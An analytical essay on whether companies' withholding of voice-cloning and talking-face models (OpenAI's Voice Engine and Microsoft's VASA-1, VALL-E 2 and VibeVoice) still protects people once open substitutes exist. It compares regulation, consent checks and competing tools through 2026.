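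Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark synthetic audio and video so that software can recognise it, and has required those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that they did. Generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marking, according to *AI Act update* by FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems until December 2027. It did not change the substance of the labelling duties, as the law firm Goodwin explains in *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

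Article 50 sets rules for labels. It does not require the consent of the person whose voice or face is copied, or set rules on who may have access to a cloning model. It also relies on watermarks and similar marks, which have the weaknesses that Chernin and Fetaya found.

US rules are patchier. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal, as Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* notes, but that decision doesn't restrict making or selling voice clones. When Consumer Reports publicised its investigation, it said no federal rules specifically covered AI voice impersonation, though it argued that companies with minimal safeguards might be breaking existing consumer-protection law.

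Campaigners were still relying on such general laws in July 2026, when the Consumer Federation of America and law students at UCLA published a complaint against Speechify, one of the four companies with a tick-box check. In *Speechify's Unfair and Deceptive Practices* (2026), the federation urged consumers to ask their state attorneys general to investigate.

Microsoft's condition is therefore too vague to check. The US robocall ban was already two months old when the company announced VASA-1, so Microsoft presumably meant something more. Someone could now argue that Europe has met the condition, but others could object that a labelling duty without a consent requirement is not "proper" regulation. Microsoft named no law or country that would settle the question, and nobody outside the company has a say in it.

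### Who judges the model

The same complaint applies to Voice Engine, because OpenAI chose the testers, saw the results and decided what to publish. A commentator in GZERO Media's *OpenAI is risk-testing Voice Engine, but the risks are clear* argued that limited testing was unnecessary because the fake Biden call and scams against parents had already shown the danger. The commentator wanted independent assessment instead, and rules that would bind every company, including those that "want to race ahead".

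Others suspected that OpenAI benefited from the alarm. Howard reported in 2019 that many academics saw the withholding of GPT-2 as an attempt to "generate media hype", and MIT Technology Review found that some researchers dismissed it as a "publicity stunt" while others called it a smart precaution. When Voice Engine appeared, Biometric Update's *OpenAI says its voice cloning tool is too effective for public release* said the company had "rung this particular bell before", including over its video generator Sora.

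None of this proves a motive, but the announcement made Voice Engine look more unusual than it was. Wright (2024) wrote in *AI experts weigh the opportunities & risks of OpenAI’s Voice Engine*, an article in the marketing magazine The Drum, that ElevenLabs and Speechify could not imitate real people, although ElevenLabs had been selling voice cloning for more than a year. Publicity can also reach people who might misuse a model. Solaiman and colleagues believed that press coverage of GPT-2 had prompted the talk of misuse they saw on forums.

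OpenAI answers that a preview warns people while they still have time to prepare. It said in June 2024 that it had meant the preview to raise awareness of what synthetic voices can do. The GZERO commentator's experience unexpectedly supports this argument. About a year before the announcement, the commentator had read a paragraph aloud in a small meeting and then heard a prototype say new things in the same voice. It was a "goosebump moment" that showed how convincing the technology had become. Howard thought the GPT-2 announcement had worked similarly, since warnings about language models had made little impression until OpenAI demonstrated one. Andrew Grotto, a security fellow at Stanford and former White House cybersecurity official, told Wright that OpenAI was "doing the right thing" by waiting for more guardrails.

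The reply convincingly defends demonstrations, but it is a weaker justification for private testing, because a company can warn the public and still let outsiders examine its model. Testing for a known risk can also be worthwhile if it measures whether the safeguards work. But OpenAI published no such measurements for Voice Engine in March or June 2024. It only described the safeguards and what its partners had built. It had been more open about GPT-2, releasing credibility scores, detection rates and its partners' findings on extremism.

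The choice of partners probably explains some of the difference. GPT-2 went to academics who studied disinformation, terrorism and bias. The Voice Engine partners that OpenAI named were mostly product companies, such as Age of Learning, which makes educational material for children, and Livox, which makes a communication app for people with disabilities. They could show what the model was good for, but they had little reason to find out how a fraudster would get past its controls.

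*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had already suggested a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access. Testers would then have less reason to fear losing their place over an unflattering report. For Voice Engine, such a board could have admitted fraud investigators and bank security teams alongside the product companies.

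## How to tell whether holding a model back still works

Restricting access to a model protects people only while the same ability is hard to get elsewhere with fewer restrictions. When OpenAI announced Voice Engine in March 2024, anyone could already get voice cloning from other providers. Microsoft's VASA-1 was further ahead of the available alternatives, so withholding it could protect people more.

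### What people could already use in 2024

Programmers could clone voices at home years before OpenAI introduced Voice Engine. *Generating and Detecting Various Types of Fake Image and Audio Content* (2025), a review of deepfake tools, lists a free program called Real-Time-Voice-Cloning from 2019, Coqui's open speech toolkit from 2021 and MetaVoice, a zero-shot model, from 2024. People who couldn't program could pay for voice cloning, since a number of start-ups already sold it when Voice Engine was introduced, some of it to the general public, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune at the time.

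VALL-E 2 had similar competition. In June 2024, the month Microsoft posted its paper, *XTTS* (Casanova, Davis and colleagues, 2024) presented a publicly available zero-shot model trained in 16 languages. Microsoft had trained VALL-E 2 only on English audiobooks.

It is harder to say whether the withheld models were better than the open ones. *ClonEval* (2025) offers a common test for voice cloning and notes the growing number of open alternatives to the original VALL-E and to Voicebox. *RVCBench* (2026) puts XTTS, OpenVoice and other open models through the same tests, one of which uses robocalls. But researchers can't test models they don't have access to, such as VALL-E 2 and Voice Engine's cloning function, so withholding a model also makes it harder to find out whether doing so helps.

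For faces, Wei, Yang and Wang of the Chinese company Tencent released the code and weights for *AniPortrait* (2024) in March 2024, shortly before Microsoft announced VASA-1. Like VASA-1, the system turns a portrait and a speech recording into a video. It works out the face's movements in three dimensions, converts them into moving points that mark features such as the lips, and uses a diffusion model to draw frames that follow the points. Drawing whole frames by diffusion takes a lot of computing, which VASA-1 avoids by using diffusion only for the movements. Impersonators therefore already had an open tool for making prepared clips, and Microsoft could still keep back only the ability to generate video live.

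### JoyVASA, seven months later

PC Gamer's *Microsoft's VASA-1 takes AI-generated video one step closer* predicted in April 2024 that someone would soon replicate VASA-1 and improve on it. By November, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2024) had at least done something close to replicating it. In *JoyVASA*, they published code for a talking-face system that generates all of a face's movements together, an aim they called "akin to" VASA-1's.

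They did not have to build all of it. In July 2024 Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LivePortrait*, had released a model that copies movements from a video of one person onto a picture of another. It represents a face as a set of three-dimensional points in a neutral pose, $x_c$, and moves them like this:

$$x = s\,(x_c R + \delta) + t$$

Here $R$ turns the head, $\delta$ shifts individual points to make an expression, and $s$ and $t$ set the face's size and position. Cao and colleagues used LivePortrait to extract $R$, $\delta$, $s$ and $t$ from real footage, then trained a diffusion model to predict them from speech alone. LivePortrait then draws the predicted motion on any face.

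The team trained this second part on an Nvidia A800 graphics card with 5,578 video clips, compared with about 500,000 for VASA-1. The gap in hours of footage is probably smaller, since some of JoyVASA's clips last several minutes. JoyVASA borrowed the part that encodes and draws faces. Training the equivalent part of VASA-1 took about seven of its ten days of training, so the earlier estimate of the cost of rebuilding VASA-1 may be too high for someone willing to reuse open parts.

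However, JoyVASA was not a full substitute for Microsoft's system. Cao and colleagues left real-time performance to future work, so Microsoft kept its lead in live video beyond November 2024. Nobody outside Microsoft could run both systems on the same test, so nobody can say how close JoyVASA came in image quality.

Voice tools have also improved. *VoiceSculptor* (2026) has fully open code and models. It generates a voice from a written description, then passes a sample of that voice to a cloning model. It outperforms other open systems on a Chinese-language test of how well they follow such descriptions, but this is weak evidence of how well it copies a real person's voice.

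HeyGen, one of Voice Engine's original partners, now has its own voice-cloning model. *HeyGen Voice* (2026) reports a blind test in which users who cloned their own voices preferred the model to ElevenLabs v4 in 62% of votes and to Cartesia Sonic 3.6 in 54%. HeyGen ran that test itself, but the model also ranked first in October 2026 on a public leaderboard from the firm Artificial Analysis. OpenAI can cut off a partner that breaks its rules, but that power must matter less to a partner that can clone voices itself.

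### VibeVoice and the attempt to recall it

Microsoft itself released one of the open substitutes, VibeVoice, on 25 August 2025. The model generates up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four speakers and can clone each speaker's voice from a recording. Microsoft meant it for research, but the MIT licence allows anyone to copy and share it.

Eleven days later, Microsoft announced that it had found people using the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent". It did not describe these uses, so the episode is not evidence of fraud or impersonation. In the first version of its notice, preserved in a copy of the repository, Microsoft (2025) said it had disabled the repository "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". It had set much the same condition for VASA-1, but this time other people already had the files. In the current notice in *VibeVoice*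 (2025), Microsoft omits that condition and says only that it removed the speech-generation code.

By then it was too late to recall the model. *vibevoice-models*, a set of copies on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, traces its version of the largest model to an upload on 4 September, the day before the date on Microsoft's notice. Volunteers made the model easier to run after Microsoft withdrew it. In August 2026 people could still download it from Hugging Face as Bezzam's *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*, which came with sample code for cloning a voice. Another developer had compressed it for Apple computers, and it runs at more than twice real-time speed on an M4 Max chip, according to *VibeVoice CoreAI*.

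The withdrawal was also partial. In late May 2026 Microsoft's repository no longer had the speech-generation code, and the online demonstration was off, but the page still linked to the weights of a smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter version. Microsoft had meanwhile added an open speech recogniser and a small real-time speech model with ready-made voices.

The safeguards released with VibeVoice are weaker than they look. Bezzam's page lists a spoken disclaimer in every clip, a hidden watermark and a log of users' requests, and *vibevoice-models* describes all three as "baked into the released weights". That cannot be true of the log, because a file of weights cannot send Microsoft a record of how someone uses it on a private computer. Anyone with basic audio software can also cut out the spoken disclaimer.

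Taking down the official code probably stopped people who would have tried the model on Microsoft's page and looked no further, but it didn't stop anyone who already had a copy or was willing to search for one.

### How the withheld abilities reached products

VASA-1 first reached the public in a restricted form. On 29 September 2025, Microsoft announced in *Introducing a more immersive chat experience with Copilot Portraits* that some adults in the United States, Britain and Canada could talk to any of 40 animated faces, with time limits per session and per day. Microsoft deliberately made the faces stylised rather than photorealistic, and users could not add their own. The announcement does not name the model behind them, but Tech Edition's *Microsoft gives Copilot AI human-like faces for real-time chats* reported that a post on Copilot's Discord server credited VASA-1.

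Less than two months later, Microsoft began to offer the part it had withheld. *Advancing Speech Innovation with Azure Speech in Microsoft Foundry* (DONGLI, 2025) introduced Photo Avatar on 20 November, "powered by Microsoft Research's VASA-1 model". Developers could choose from 30 ready-made faces or have a custom one made from a single image. Gulf Air, Bahrain's national airline, was already testing the avatars for staff training.

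At first Microsoft's staff set up each custom face by hand. According to Microsoft's documentation, customers had to apply for access, and if the picture showed a real person, they also had to supply a video of that person reading a consent statement. In June, Microsoft's *Generally Available* (2026) announced a self-service version that cut the work from weeks to hours and removed a bottleneck that had limited custom faces to "a small number of partners". According to a mid-2026 reply on Microsoft's support forum, reviewing an access request usually took one or two weeks.

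These launches are hard to reconcile with Microsoft's promise not to release an API or product until it was certain that people would use VASA-1 responsibly and under "proper regulations". The November announcement does not mention the promise. The review and the consent video may be Microsoft's attempt to meet the condition on responsible use. On regulation, the preview began more than eight months before Europe's labelling duties took effect.

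OpenAI moved more slowly. In 2025, it told TechCrunch that it was still testing Voice Engine with a limited set of partners, as BGR reported that May. In December, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) described "broader access" to Custom Voices, the name OpenAI had planned to use in March 2024. The company limited access to "eligible customers" to keep the technology safe. The cloned voices now ran on newer speech models, and Salama did not mention Voice Engine.

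As of October 2026, OpenAI requires more than a ticked box before an organisation can copy a voice. The organisation first has to go through OpenAI's sales team. The speaker then reads out a set sentence, available in 16 languages, declaring that they own the voice and agree to its use. The upload fails if they depart from the script. A second recording supplies the voice to copy, and OpenAI rejects it if it comes from a different person. Each organisation can make up to 20 voices.

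Any API customer can also create a voice from a written description, but OpenAI forbids requests for the voices of named people or children. In ChatGPT, users still get only preset voices, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes added safeguards to stop the model from imitating a real person.

Microsoft has not released VALL-E 2 under that name either, but it sells the same ability. By April 2026, approved customers could clone a voice from a ten-second sample with its MAI-Voice-1 model. Microsoft's *Introducing MAI-Voice-2* (2026) announced a version for 15 languages on 2 June. The post gives the sample length as 5 to 60 seconds, while Microsoft's *MAI-Voice-2* page gives 10 to 60. In a listening test with 2,222 responses, 45.5% favoured the generated speech, 44% favoured the real recordings, and the rest were ties.

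Customers who want to clone a voice with MAI-Voice-2 apply for approval and then upload a recorded consent statement with the voice sample, according to Microsoft's *MAI-Voice-2 Model Card* (2026). Microsoft's standard statement names the speaker and the company that will use the voice, which makes the recording harder to reuse elsewhere than one of OpenAI's generic sentence. A fraudster whose application was approved could still use an open model such as VibeVoice to clone the speaker's voice and generate the statement, so Microsoft's claim that "no unlicensed voice cloning is possible" with these checks is too strong.

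xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asks for much less. xAI's *Custom Voices*, a guide last updated on 15 October 2026, invites users to upload a clip and start using the voice immediately. Each team gets up to 30 voices free through xAI's website, while only enterprise customers can create them through the API. The audio file is the only thing the API requires, and the guide describes no consent recording. xAI excludes Illinois, which has a strict law on biometric data such as voiceprints, but does not give its reason.

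| Service in 2026 | Who can clone a voice | Longest sample | Proof of consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Custom Voices | Eligible organisations, through the sales team | 60 seconds | A set sentence in the same voice |
| Microsoft MAI-Voice-2 | Customers whose application Microsoft approves | 60 seconds | A statement naming the speaker and the company |
| xAI Custom Voices | Users in the United States, except Illinois | 120 seconds | None in the guide |

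### Whether substitutes changed the companies' decisions

Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft said it had relaxed its restrictions because other people's tools had made them pointless. Salama presented Custom Voices as a way for organisations to speak to customers in a "unique brand voice", and Microsoft said much the same about custom faces. In March 2024, OpenAI explained a change of plan by citing feedback from policymakers and others, but that change was towards more caution.

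OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came closest to the argument at a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025. Lichtenberg (2025), in *AI’s voice mimicking software is so powerful that Sam Altman is terrified*, quotes him telling bankers that OpenAI's decision not to release the technology "does not mean it does not exist". Altman added that some bad actor would release it, since "this is not a super difficult thing to do". He said this to explain why banks had to stop trusting voices, and did not offer it as a reason for OpenAI to release anything.

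The products came out after JoyVASA and VibeVoice, but this order does not show that the availability of substitutes prompted their release. OpenAI withheld voice cloning in 2024 while start-ups were openly selling it, so the existence of substitutes was not enough on its own to make OpenAI release. Demand from business customers, better consent checks or the end of the 2024 election could each also explain the timing.

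### Is it futile to hold back once substitutes exist?

Altman's remark contains the main argument against withholding. If criminals can use another tool, a company that withholds its model prevents no fraud and deprives honest users of something valuable. JoyVASA and VibeVoice strengthen this argument, at least where the criminals have some technical skill.

The argument assumes, though, that people who want to misuse a model will go to the trouble of finding another, and many apparently don't. Open cloning code was available from 2019, yet the wave of fake celebrity clips on 4chan came only after ElevenLabs opened its free beta in 2023. Better sound quality may also have contributed, but convenience clearly matters to people making trouble for fun.

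Chris Smith conceded in BGR in 2025 that scammers were already cloning voices without OpenAI's help, but argued that a cheap tool in ChatGPT would make cloning easier still and that ordinary users would abuse the tool too. OpenAI says that more than 150 million people a week now talk to ChatGPT through features such as voice and dictation. Few of them would install a model from a code repository.

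This defence of withholding gets weaker as other companies make cloning equally convenient. Casual misuse depends on the easiest tool that works well enough, which may not be the best open model. xAI offers free clones through a website, and several of the services that Consumer Reports tested require users to do little more than tick a box, so OpenAI's restrictions now keep a casual impersonator from only one of several convenient tools.

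Defenders of withholding also argue that it gives other people time to prepare, and the results on this are mixed. Withholding VASA-1 gave the public at least seven months before a similar open system appeared, and longer for live video. Withholding OpenAI's voice model could give people little time, because substitutes were already available. OpenAI could still issue a warning, and in March 2024 its first request was to end voice authentication. The warning may have persuaded some banks, but sixteen months later Altman was "terrified" to learn that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint for moving large sums.

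There is also a moral argument for withholding a model, which does not depend on how many crimes this prevents. OpenAI can decline to supply an impersonator whom someone else will supply, just as a pharmacist can refuse a forged prescription that another pharmacy might fill. The comparison is weaker when refusal also hurts people with a good claim to the tool, such as patients losing their speech. A hospital could apply for Custom Voices, but a patient acting alone would have to get past a corporate sales team.

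Even someone convinced by the futility argument has reason to treat a controlled service differently from published weights. If OpenAI or Microsoft finds that fraudsters are getting past its checks, it can tighten the checks or close the service. Microsoft could do neither with the published weights of VibeVoice after the first eleven days.
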